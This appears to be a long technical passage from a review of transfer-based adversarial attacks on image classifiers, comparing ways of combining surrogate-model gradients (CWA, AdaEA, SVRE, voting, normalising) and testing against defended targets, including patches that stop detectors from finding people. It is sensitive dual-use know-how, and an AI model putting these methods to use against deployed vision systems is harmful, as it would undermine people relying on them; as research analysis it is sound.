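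Ravikumar and colleagues show how one gradient can dominate a sum, using three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One network receives the image at full precision, while the other two first round every pixel value to 1 bit or 2 bits. For one image, late in the attack, the summed gradient had almost the same sign pattern as the full-precision network's gradient, while the vote's direction was visibly different. If the three gradients were unrelated, such a close match would require a ratio of 10 or more.

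They do not investigate why this network's gradient was so large, but their robustness figures suggest a reason. At a budget of 0.01, the ensemble was 8.43 times as accurate under attack as the full-precision network alone, so that network cannot have been more than 12% accurate. The two rounding networks were each more than six times as accurate as the full-precision network. By late in the attack, the full-precision network had therefore probably been fooled, but the other two had not. In an untargeted attack, a fooled network has a larger gradient than networks that are not yet fooled.

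Domination was especially harmful in this ensemble, because the attack generally had to fool two of the three members, and examples made on other networks transferred poorly to networks that round to 1 or 2 bits. So following the full-precision network alone was a bad way to fool a second member. If the members differ only in their random initialisation, most examples that fool one also fool the others, and domination should do less harm.

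An attack could instead leave out the members it has already fooled. Ravikumar and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which averages only the gradients of the networks that voted for the ensemble's current prediction. While that prediction is correct, the rule excludes every fooled member. The vote on signs still did better, possibly because gradient sizes also differ among members that are not fooled, or because ignored members go back to classifying the image correctly.

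Voting may suit these ensembles for another reason. Rounding has no useful derivative, so the attack has to approximate the gradients of the rounding networks. With a budget of 2.6 levels, a pixel's 1-bit value changes only if the pixel starts close to the rounding threshold. The size of an approximate gradient entry is therefore a poor guide to how the loss will respond, and discarding it loses little useful information.

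The attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet ensembles were white-box and used no momentum, so they don't show which rule transfers better to a held-out target. The only direct evidence of domination is the single image, and the paper shows the vote's advantage shrinking at larger budgets for only one CIFAR-10 ensemble.

### The mirror example

In the earlier three-surrogate example, the vote gave up most of the gain in the total loss. The following gradients show what can go wrong with the sum:

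$$g_1 = (10, -8, 6), \qquad g_2 = (-1, 1, 1), \qquad g_3 = (-1, 1, -1)$$

They add up to $(8, -6, 6)$, which has the same signs as $g_1$. The signs themselves add up to $(-1, 1, 1)$. In units of $\alpha$, the linearised gains are:

| Rule | Step | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-sign | (1, −1, 1) | 24 | −1 | −3 | 20 |
| Vote | (−1, 1, 1) | −12 | 3 | 1 | −8 |

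Sum-then-sign gives the same step as surrogate 1 alone and raises only that surrogate's loss. The vote, which happens to give the same step as surrogate 2 alone, raises two of the three losses but lowers their total.

Which step is better depends on why $g_1$ is large. If surrogate 1 is already fooled, the gain of 24 is mostly wasted, and the attack should focus on the other two. If surrogate 1 still classifies the image correctly and is just more sensitive to its pixels, the vote's loss of 12 may be a serious setback. These cases cannot be told apart from the gradients alone.

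### Dividing each gradient by its own norm

Normalise-then-sum, here with the L1 norm, takes the step

$$d = \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_1}\right)$$

In the mirror example, the norms are 24, 3 and 3. The normalised gradients are $(0.42, -0.33, 0.25)$, $(-0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$ and $(-0.33, 0.33, -0.33)$, and their sum is $(-0.25, 0.33, 0.25)$, whose signs agree with the vote.

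In the earlier example, the gradients were $(0.9, 0.5, -0.2)$, $(-0.1, 0.4, -0.3)$ and $(-0.1, -0.2, 0.1)$, with L1 norms of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The normalised gradients add up to $(0.19, 0.31, -0.25)$, which has the same signs as the raw sum. Normalising by the L2 norm instead gives the same signs in both examples.

The rule can agree with either method because it removes only one of the two kinds of magnitude. A vote removes both, but normalising divides all of a surrogate's entries by the same number, so a strong pixel stays strong relative to that surrogate's other pixels. The 0.9 in the earlier example is large even compared with the rest of surrogate 1's gradient, and it still outweighs the other two entries after normalising. The 10 in the mirror example is large mainly because everything in $g_1$ is large.

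The step also has a simple interpretation. No step within the limit can raise surrogate $k$'s linearised loss by more than $\alpha\|g_k\|_1$. Normalise-then-sum maximises the sum of

$$\frac{g_k \cdot d}{\alpha \|g_k\|_1}$$

over the surrogates, which is the gain each one gets as a share of its best possible gain:

| Gradients | Step chosen by | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
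| Mirror example | Sum-then-sign | 1.00 | −0.33 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| | Vote and normalise-then-sum | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Earlier example | Vote | −0.13 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| | Sum-then-sign and normalise-then-sum | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.75 |

Multiplying one surrogate's loss by 100 would change the raw sum of the gradients but not the sum of the normalised gradients. Normalising each gradient before summing therefore makes sense when the scales of the losses are arbitrary. It does not stop near-copies of a model from counting more than once.

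Normalising also restores the influence of surrogates that may be better ignored. In the earlier targeted example with two fooled surrogates and unrelated gradients, the normalised step would agree with the third surrogate at only 70% of the pixels, compared with 75% under a vote.

### When a small gradient is only noise

A very small surrogate gradient may be uninformative. Gradient masking, for instance, can make a network's gradient tiny and nearly random. Such a gradient has little effect on a raw sum, but normalising scales it up to the same size as the others.

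Suppose two sound surrogates have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 at every pixel, and a third has a gradient of pure noise. The errors are independent and normally distributed. The table gives the percentage of wrong signs.

| Size of the noisy gradient relative to a sound one | Sum-then-sign | Normalise-then-sum | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 29 | 31 |
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| 10 | 46 | 29 | 31 |

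Without the random third surrogate, the sum of the two sound ones would be wrong 24% of the time. With normalising, the random surrogate adds five percentage points to that error rate, however large the noise is. Sum-then-sign does better than normalising if the noisy gradient is small and much worse if it is large. With the vote, the three surrogates together are no more reliable than one sound surrogate.

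An attacker who knows that a surrogate's gradients are useless should remove that surrogate from the ensemble. The attacker cannot identify such a surrogate from its gradient norm, because a working network that is confident in the true class also has a tiny gradient.

### The common weakness attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, propose an attack that contains something close to normalise-then-sum. Their common weakness attack, CWA, looks for an image that lies near a peak of every surrogate's loss, in a region where the loss is flat. They expect a held-out network to have a peak nearby too. The version with momentum repeats four steps:

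1. Move a trial copy of the image by about one level per pixel in the direction that lowers the ensemble's loss.
2. Go through the surrogates one after another. For each, compute the gradient at the trial image, divide it by its L2 norm, add it to an inner buffer, and move the trial image along that buffer without taking signs.
3. Add the trial image's total displacement to the outer momentum buffer.
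4. Move the real image by 3.2 levels per pixel in the direction of the outer buffer's sign.

The first, backward step makes the attack compute its gradients at a slightly worse image. This favours regions where the loss stays high when the image changes a little. Chen, Zhang and colleagues added the normalisation because the gradients varied in scale, which made their unnormalised method incompatible with the backward step.

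The inner buffer has a decay factor of 1, and the printed algorithm never resets it, so it is a running sum of normalised gradients from all the surrogates. The trial steps are also much larger than the paper suggests when it calls them small. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so the entries of a gradient with an L2 norm of 1 have a root-mean-square size of 0.0026. The printed step size of 50 raises this to 0.13 on the 0–1 scale, or 33 levels, which is about twice the budget. Clipping must then put many trial pixels at the edge of the budget, on the side given by the sign of the inner buffer. In effect, much of the attack is normalise-then-sum with momentum, though it computes each surrogate's gradient at a different trial image.

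The theory behind it is less convincing than the construction. Let $p_k$ be the peak of surrogate $k$'s loss nearest to the image and let $M$ be a constant that depends on the curvature. At a point where the surrogates' gradients sum to zero, Chen, Zhang and colleagues derive

$$\sum_k \|x - p_k\|_2^2 \;\le\; M \sum_k \|g_k\|_2^2 \;=\; -2M \sum_{j<k} g_j \cdot g_k$$

They conclude that the attack should make the gradients more alike, and they show that the normalised version raises their cosine similarity. But with two surrogates, the gradients at such a point are exactly opposite, so their cosine similarity is −1 however close the two peaks are. The bound shrinks as the peaks approach each other because both gradients get shorter, but normalising removes the information about their length. The case for the normalised steps therefore rests on experiments.

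The experiments used six surrogates (four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained transformer, XCiT-S12) and 31 held-out models and defences. The attacks ran for ten iterations with a budget of 16/255. The baseline was MI-FGSM with averaged logits. The version of CWA without the backward step succeeded on the transformer ViT-B/16 nearly 30% more often than the baseline. The full attack had a similar lead on state-of-the-art defences.

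Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain that plain averaging lets the other surrogates overwhelm the only one that resembles the target. Normalising would help if that surrogate also had a small gradient, but they do not report gradient sizes. In their comparison, their attack also replaces averaged logits with separate losses, and one joint gradient with gradients at successive trial images. The full attack needs twice as much computation per iteration as MI-FGSM, but with half the usual number of iterations it still outperformed the competing attacks at every iteration count tested for them. Extra computation is therefore not the main reason for its lead.

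Another group's results also favour CWA. Before adding their own improvements, Zhang, Yao and Wang ran six advanced attacks on a pool of eight surrogates. CWA had the highest success rate on all five defences and on Google's image-recognition service. On an adversarially trained network, for instance, it reached 82.7%, compared with 59.2% to 75.1% for the others.

A test on object detectors comes closer to showing an imbalance between surrogates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, to make adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that stop a detector from finding people. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, in percent, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

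| Patch made on | Tested on YOLOv3 | Tested on YOLOv5 | Average over eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 12.35 | 69.21 | 51.34 |
| YOLOv5 alone | 34.17 | 7.98 | 36.10 |
| Both, averaged losses | 8.08 | 19.21 | 31.48 |
| Both, CWA | 2.32 | 2.06 | 9.85 |

Averaging the losses made the attack stronger on YOLOv3 but weaker on YOLOv5, compared with the patches made on one detector. This would happen if YOLOv3's gradient outweighed YOLOv5's. CWA found a patch that worked very well on both detectors, so they do not require different patches. However, a patch has no per-pixel budget, and these attacks used the Adam optimiser instead of sign steps, so the result may not carry over to MI-FGSM.

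### Weighting surrogates by how well their steps transfer

An attacker can also choose the weights by testing the surrogates on one another. AdaEA, from Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, does this at every iteration. It takes a trial sign step along each surrogate's gradient and measures how much that step raises the other surrogates' losses compared with their own trial steps:

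$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1} \sum_{k \ne i} \frac{J_k\big(x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(g_i), y\big)}{J_k\big(x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(g_k), y\big)}, \qquad (w_1, \dots, w_K) = \text{softmax}(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K)$$

The attack then averages the surrogates' logits with these weights. The trial steps use only the signs of the gradients, so a large gradient does not by itself give a surrogate a large weight. An advantage over normalise-then-sum is that a surrogate with gradient masking should get a small weight, because its steps would have little effect on the other surrogates.

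However, the weights can let some surrogates dominate in a new way. With the default $\beta = 10$, a surrogate whose average loss ratio is 0.9 gets 20 times the weight of one whose ratio is 0.6. Near-copies also benefit, since each one's step works well on the other. If two near-copies have a loss ratio of 0.95 on each other, and every other pair of surrogates has a ratio of 0.5, the near-copies get 47.5% of the weight each and the third surrogate gets 5%, so an attacker who added the third for diversity would get little from it.

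AdaEA's other component filters out pixels where the surrogates disagree. At each pixel, the three colour channels of a surrogate's gradient form a vector. The filter compares the directions of these vectors across surrogates and sets the combined gradient to zero where their average cosine similarity is −0.3 or lower. This is less strict than the rule that moves a pixel only if all surrogates agree.

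Chen, Yin and colleagues tested the two components separately on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of I-FGSM. The surrogates were two convolutional networks and two small transformers. The average success rates on held-out models, in percent, were:

| Combination | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 29.96 | 23.94 | 27.29 |
| With adaptive weights | 39.48 | 40.18 | 39.79 |
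| With the filter | 38.31 | 47.57 | 42.42 |
| With both | 40.85 | 49.69 | 44.78 |

The filter and adaptive weighting together gained 17.5 points (the paper's table lists 22.4). The filter alone gained 15.1 points, so adding adaptive weighting gained only 2.4 more. On ImageNet, the full method gained only 3 points, from 46.4% to 49.4%.

The size of the filter's effect is puzzling. With four surrogates, the average cosine over all pairs cannot fall below −1/3, so a threshold of −0.3 removes very little. If the gradients were unrelated, the filter would block about 3.5% of the points. The text describes comparing the threshold with this overall average, but the printed formula compares it with each surrogate's own score, which would affect 19% of the points for any one surrogate. It is hard to judge how the filter works without knowing which version produced the results.

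### Removing conflicts

Gradient alignment, the method by Zhang, Yao and Wang that removes conflicts before adding, left the signs unchanged in the earlier example. In the mirror example it changes them. The mean of $g_2$ and $g_3$ is $(-1, 1, 0)$, and $g_1$ points strongly against it. Removing the opposing component leaves

$$g_1' = (10, -8, 6) + 9 \times (-1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 6)$$

Treating the other two gradients the same way, with the original gradients as the reference, gives a sum of about $(0.8, 1.6, 7.3)$. The step is therefore $(1, 1, 1)$, which changes the three losses by 8, 1 and −1. This compromise differs from the steps given by the raw sum and the vote, and it raises two of the three losses as well as the total.

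The method probably has much less to remove from real gradients. If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of −0.02 with the mean of the others, the opposing component makes up only 0.04% of its squared length. The method also does nothing about a large gradient that is unrelated to the others. Both limits are consistent with its small gains in transfer tests.

In the same experiment, when the attack averaged logits, giving each surrogate its own random transformation of the image raised the success rate from 82.3% to 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for gradient alignment. Averaging away features that depend on the exact input may therefore matter more here than resolving conflicts between the surrogates.

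### Variance reduction does not equalise the gradients

SVRE, the attack by Xiong and colleagues that uses randomly chosen surrogates in an inner loop, also aims to stop differences between surrogates from distorting the update, but it does not correct for gradient size. At the first trial image, the chosen surrogate's two gradients in the SVRE formula cancel, leaving the ordinary ensemble gradient. In the mirror example with averaged losses, the first trial step would therefore follow surrogate 1, whichever surrogate SVRE picked. Later trial steps add the change in the chosen surrogate's gradient since the start of the loop, which also tends to be larger for a surrogate with a large gradient.

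SVRE's gains must therefore come from something else, such as the extra trial points or the accumulation over them. When Xiong and colleagues used I-FGSM as the base attack, SVRE raised average success on ordinary held-out networks from 62.8% to 79.0%, a larger gain than with MI-FGSM. But they kept a momentum buffer in SVRE's inner loop, while the baseline had no momentum, so part of the 16-point gain is probably the usual benefit of momentum.

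SVRE did not always outperform plain averaging in later tests by Chen, Yin and colleagues. With I-FGSM on ImageNet, both had a success rate of 46.4%. With MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, SVRE's success rate was 23.0%, compared with 37.1% for plain averaging and 54.8% for AdaEA.

The studies also used inner loops of different lengths. Xiong and colleagues ran four trial steps per surrogate, or 16 for four surrogates, while Chen, Yin and colleagues ran only 4 in total, which they described as the default. The shorter loop may have weakened SVRE, but it does not explain why SVRE fell 14 points below plain averaging. In the original experiments, success rose with the number of trial steps up to about 16, so even a short loop should have helped. The studies also differ in dataset, budget and surrogates, and half of the surrogates in the later study were transformers. An attacker cannot assume that an advantage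 measured on Inception networks and a ResNet will hold for such a mixed ensemble.

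## Comparing update rules fairly

Xiong and colleagues found that SVRE transferred better than plain averaging, while Chen, Yin and colleagues found that it sometimes transferred much worse. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* adds a third comparison, with four convolutional surrogates and eight held-out targets. SVRE again transferred better, with an average success rate of 79.8%, compared with 72.6% for plain averaging of logits and 73.2% for CWA. When the attacks also used the translation method, CWA fell to 65.1% and plain averaging rose to 79.0%. These changes in ranking suggest that the comparisons depend on much more than the update rule.

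### What "better" can mean

One update rule can beat another on the surrogates, which shows that it optimises better, or on a held-out target, which shows that it transfers better. It can also fool more surrogates with a single image, which is the natural measure when the target is itself a voting ensemble, as in the white-box test by Ravikumar and colleagues. Finally, it can succeed more often for the same visible change to the image or the same amount of computation.

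These measures can disagree. In an invented example, Rule A fools three surrogates on 100%, 90% and 50% of images. It computes 30 gradients per image and changes pixels by 6 levels on average. Rule B fools the same surrogates on 80%, 76% and 75% of images, with 60 gradients per image and an average change of 10 levels.

| Measure (invented figures, in percent) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on the surrogates | 80 | 77 |
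| Images that fool all three surrogates | 45 | 70 |
| Success on a held-out target | 40 | 48 |
| The same, with an average change of 6 levels for both | 40 | 36 |
| The same, with 60 gradients for both | 50 | 48 |

Rule B transfers better in the plain comparison, but not if a smaller budget brings its average change down to 6 levels or if Rule A gets twice as many steps.

Papers also define "success" differently. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count an attack as successful if it changes the target's prediction. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* counts every wrong label after the attack, including any that were wrong before it. Its networks had ImageNet weights and no further training on medical images, so they would probably have mislabelled many of the images without an attack. Its 100% success rate for transformers on chest X-rays is therefore hard to interpret.

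### What a comparison must hold fixed

Two rules with the same nominal step size can move pixels by different amounts. Suppose one attack takes a majority vote of three surrogates' gradient signs, while another averages the signs without taking the sign of the result. If the gradients are unrelated, the vote moves every pixel by $\alpha$, but the averaged signs move it by only $0.5\alpha$ on average. With 20 surrogates, that average falls to $0.18\alpha$. A difference in success could then come from step length, and this effect would grow with the ensemble. It is fairer to give each rule its own best step size, as long as the tester finds it on a network other than the final target.

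The number of iterations can reverse a ranking if one update rule keeps improving while the other overfits. Even for a single attack, adding iterations can help or hurt. BlackboxBench found that MI-FGSM did worse with 50 iterations than with 10, but when Djilani and colleagues ran it for five times as many iterations, its success rate on a standard ResNet-50 rose from 88.8% to 93.8%. Their surrogate was a wide ResNet, which is closely related to the target, so overfitting to it may have done less harm. Reporting the success rate after every iteration avoids having to choose a single iteration count.

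Attacks that run for the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares CWA with SSA-CWA, which averages each surrogate's gradient over several copies of the image with altered frequencies. Both combine the surrogates in the same way, but the altered copies raised success by 6 to 26 points across three held-out networks and two target classes. If only one of two rules being compared used such extra gradients, they could easily hide the effect of the rules. Running times vary even more than success rates. In the tests in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, AdaEA took 88.7 minutes to attack 1,000 images and CWA took 9.1, although their success rates were within a point of each other.

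Both rules should also use the same loss, computed separately for each surrogate. An attack that averages logits has only one gradient per step, with no separate signs to add up, so comparing it with a vote changes the loss as well as the order of operations. The choice of loss also affects how much normalising the surrogates' gradients matters. It should matter less with a margin loss than with cross-entropy, because a margin loss gives residuals of the same size for all surrogates that the attack has not yet fooled.

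A ranking of update rules from untargeted attacks may not hold for targeted ones, because once the surrogate is fooled, its gradient tends to be large in an untargeted attack and tiny in a targeted one. Untargeted attacks also reach 100% success sooner, so Liu and colleagues lowered the perturbation budget to 2/255 for their untargeted test.

Momentum can triple the average pixel change within the same budget, so a shared $\epsilon$ does not guarantee equally visible changes. A tester can shrink the budget of the rule that makes larger changes until the averages match, or plot success against average change. Reporting more measures of distortion does not always add information. For images of a given size, the peak signal-to-noise ratio and the Euclidean size of the change determine each other, so they ranked the attacks on transformers in opposite orders in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. The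 study found almost no correlation between success and distortion, but transfer between transformers succeeded 91% to 93% of the time on average for every pair of networks, which left little variation in success to explain.

A close relationship between surrogates and targets can be the most misleading factor. The ensemble attack in the same medical study combined gradients from all the networks in a family and then attacked networks from that family, so it seems to have used the targets' own gradients. Its "black-box" success rate was 92.3%, compared with about 81% for attacks on a single surrogate. In the white-box tests, its success rate was 93.4%, compared with at least 97.7% for the iterative single-surrogate attacks.

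One experiment in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* has a similar problem. Examples made on four VGG networks fooled VGG-19 on 99.9% of images, but VGG-19 appears to have been one of the four. The same examples fooled the transformer ViT-B on only 45.4%. The ensemble's average success falls from 65.6% to 55.2% when the average leaves out VGG-19 and the other ordinary convolutional target, DenseNet-121.

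Finally, small differences may be due to chance. With 100 images and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 points. With the 5,000 images used in *RobustBlack*, it is 0.7 points.

### What more surrogates add

Liu and colleagues collected 64 ImageNet classifiers, ranging from the early convolutional network AlexNet to vision transformers, and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. They used SSA-CWA to make targeted examples from 100 images, with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. The seven held-out targets included Swin transformers and two kinds of convolutional network, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. Success rates roughly followed

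$$\text{success rate} = a \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates. The slope $a$ depends on the target's architecture and the class the attacker wants, while $C$ also varies with the attack's settings. The typical error of the fit is 5 to 6 points.

Under this formula, going from 4 to 8 surrogates gains as much as going from 32 to 64. Each further gain of the same size requires doubling the number of surrogates, although the paper describes this as exponential convergence. The line must also flatten before it reaches 100%.

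With few surrogates, success varied widely depending on which networks were in the ensemble. Architectural similarity between surrogates and targets may explain part of this variation, and part of the rise in success as ensembles grew. Seven of the 64 surrogates are ResNets or wide ResNets, which are closely related to the ResNeXt targets. A random ensemble contains at least one of these seven 11% of the time with one surrogate, 38% with four and 88% with 16. Larger ensembles also average out more of the individual networks' peculiarities. Repeating the experiment without the seven related surrogates would separate these two effects.

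Liu and colleagues also derive a theoretical rate. Let $\hat{x}$ be the image that minimises the average loss on $T$ surrogates, and $x^*$ the one that minimises the expected loss over all models. For cross-entropy, they conclude that the expected loss of $\hat{x}$ exceeds that of $x^*$ by about $D/(2T)$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. With 150,528 pixel values and 64 surrogates, the predicted gap is 1,176, although the losses in their experiments are usually between 0 and 10. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at the best image, but the perturbation budget can prevent pixels from reaching the values where this holds. It also assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the targets, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true of their networks.

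Every ensemble in the main experiment combined gradients with CWA's method, which is closely related to normalise-then-sum, so the rise in success is not evidence for a particular way of combining them. In a separate comparison, MI-FGSM with summed logits also improved as the ensemble grew, but it did worse than SSA-CWA. The two attacks differ in their image transformations and number of gradients as well as in how they combine surrogates.

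Liu and colleagues attribute MI-FGSM's weaker results to gradient conflict. They say that as the ensemble grows, the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancel, so the combined gradient shrinks to zero and optimisation stops. But a small gradient cannot stop MI-FGSM by itself. The average of 30 unrelated gradients of equal length is only 18% as long as one of them, but MI-FGSM normalises it and takes its sign, so the step stays the same size. Conflict could still make the step's direction worse, but measuring the gradient's size would not show this.

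In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, plain averaging kept improving as surrogates were added. In untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps, the success rate of MI-FGSM with averaged logits rose from 72.6% with four surrogates to 93.2% with 20.

The paper's selective ensemble attack gets most of this gain without the extra computation. At each step, it picks four of the 20 surrogates at random and takes an ordinary MI-FGSM step on their averaged logits. It reached 88.4% using the same number of gradients as the attack on a fixed set of four. Ten draws include about 18 different surrogates on average, so the momentum buffer combines gradients from many networks and averages out their peculiarities along with the variation from step to step. Success rose quickly as the pool grew from 4 to 20 networks, and more slowly between 20 and 40.

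The selective attack uses the same aggregation rule as its baseline, so its advantage comes from the choice of surrogates. In a smaller test, three fixed surrogates gave an average success rate of 30.8% on four defended targets. Rotating through four surrogates, three at a time, raised the average to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%.

### Diversity and flatness

The same paper compared ensembles of four related networks with a mixed ensemble that took one network from each family. Averaged over the six targets that remain after excluding VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, the success rates of MI-FGSM with averaged logits were:

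| Surrogates | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Four VGGs | 55.2 |
| Four ResNets | 65.6 |
| Four dual-path networks | 67.4 |
| Four DenseNets | 69.9 |
| One from each family | 71.9 |

The mixed ensemble beat the average of the four families by 7.4 points but the best family by only 2.0, so mixing helps an attacker more when they don't know which family will transfer best.

The paper also measured how similar the surrogates' gradients were during an attack. The average cosine similarity was 0.0062 with three surrogates and 0.0055 with four, and the figures for the gradients' signs were nearly the same. Two sign patterns with a cosine of 0.006 match at 50.3% of the pixels, barely more than chance, so a surrogate's sign at any one pixel gives very little information about another network's. These averages are better evidence than the single image that Xiong and colleagues examined. The drop from 0.0062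 to 0.0055, which the paper interprets as greater diversity, is so small that it only weakly supports a link between diversity and transfer.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give a theoretical reason to want diversity. They treat the surrogates and the possible targets as samples from two different distributions of models. In outline, their bound is

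$$\text{loss on targets} \;\le\; \text{loss on surrogates} + \text{sharpness} + \text{discrepancy}$$

Here "loss" is the attacker's loss, so lower values mean a stronger attack. Sharpness is high if a small change to the image makes the attack much weaker. Discrepancy is high if the surrogates and targets respond differently to adversarial examples. The attack should therefore use surrogates with varied weaknesses and search for an image in a flat region of the loss.

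Treating the two distributions separately is more realistic than assuming that a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT target come from the same one. But the attacker cannot compute the discrepancy, because it depends on the unknown targets. Guarantees of this kind are also weak for small ensembles. Zheng and colleagues take as background the PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds the gap between average loss on a sample and expected loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of $n$ surrogates, the theorem leaves room for a gap of at least

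$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. At 95% confidence, this is 0.85 for four surrogates and 0.24 for 64, even if surrogates and targets come from the same distribution.

The theory starts from an average of the surrogates' losses, which would give sum-then-sign if the attack took one sign at the end. However, sharpness and discrepancy do not depend on how an attack reached the image, so the bound gives no reason to prefer summing the gradients before taking the sign over taking each gradient's sign first. Zheng and colleagues report that their attack, which searches for flat regions with perturbations tailored to each surrogate, outperformed 23 others, but a gain from flatness or diversity could occur under any aggregation rule.

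### Defended targets

The success of transfer attacks on defended networks depends on the defence. Liu and colleagues report that larger ensembles raised success on two adversarially trained networks by more than 20 points, but those networks used training methods from 2016 and 2017. The selective ensemble attack, using only undefended surrogates, fooled two networks of the same generation on 89.6% and 93.6% of images.

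*RobustBlack* used nine stronger targets from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, and a perturbation budget of 4/255. With a standard wide ResNet as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 1.7% of images. It succeeded on 0.6% of images against Swin-L, a large transformer defended by adversarial training and extensive data augmentation.

The small budget is only part of the reason. At what appears to be 16/255, MI-FGSM fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 88.8% of images and the robust one on 10.5%. Using a larger number of standard surrogates did not help much either. BASES, an attack by Cai and colleagues that queries the target to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets, used ten standard surrogates at 4/255. Its success rate was 81.1% on the standard ResNet-50 but only 2.8% on an adversarially trained one.

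A high rank on RobustBench doesn't guarantee resistance to transfer attacks. MI-FGSM fooled the second-ranked target, which combines a robust network with a standard one, more often than it fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that examples made on standard surrogates exploit the standard component, which would be another effect of similarity between surrogate and target.

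They then replaced the standard surrogates with robust ones. The table gives success rates in percent for BASES and for GHOST, which randomly alters one surrogate's internal connections to imitate an ensemble.

| Attack | Surrogates | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Standard | 49.36 | 0.53 |
| GHOST | Robust | 17.95 | 8.16 |
| BASES | Standard | 81.08 | 1.26 |
| BASES | Robust | 17.94 | 12.55 |

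Averaged over all the attacks, robust surrogates raised success on robust targets by about 6.4 points and lowered it on the standard target by 35.2 points. BASES may have benefited from a surrogate that resembled the target, because its robust ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L with the same kind of defence. But GHOST gained 7.6 points on Swin-L using only a robust wide ResNet. The gradients also suggest that the surrogate's robustness itself helps. Over 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even across different architectures.

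Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that attacks made on robust surrogates transferred better to standard targets too. They attacked one surrogate at a time, so they did not test ways to combine gradients from several models. They used a momentum attack that averages gradients over 20 brightness levels of the image, with a perturbation budget of 16. The surrogates were four small architectures and the targets were eight larger ones, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in percent, so lower values mean stronger attacks.

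| Surrogates | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Standard | 48.09 | 32.88 |

The robust targets resisted attacks from standard surrogates better than their accuracy alone suggests. The robust versions of the larger networks classified only about 59% to 69% of clean images correctly, so an accuracy of 48% under attack is a drop of at most about 20 points.

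The two studies may disagree about standard targets because their robust surrogates were not equally robust. Awad and colleagues trained theirs with a budget of only 2/255, and their ResNet-50 kept 13.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack* kept 35.0% at the same 4/255 budget under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Perhaps a little robustness makes a surrogate's gradients more general, while a lot makes them unlike those of standard networks. However, the attack budgets also differed by a factor of four, and neither study varied only the surrogates' robustness.

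An attacker who does not know whether the target is robust could combine robust and standard surrogates, and the aggregation rule might matter a great deal. Adversarial training smooths the loss, so a robust surrogate may have a much smaller gradient than a standard one, and the standard surrogates would dominate a raw sum. Normalising the gradients or voting on their signs would restore the robust surrogate's influence. In an untargeted attack, a robust surrogate that is less confident in the true class would have a larger residual, which would partly offset the difference in gradient size. Neither study measured gradient sizes or compared aggregation rules on a mixed ensemble.
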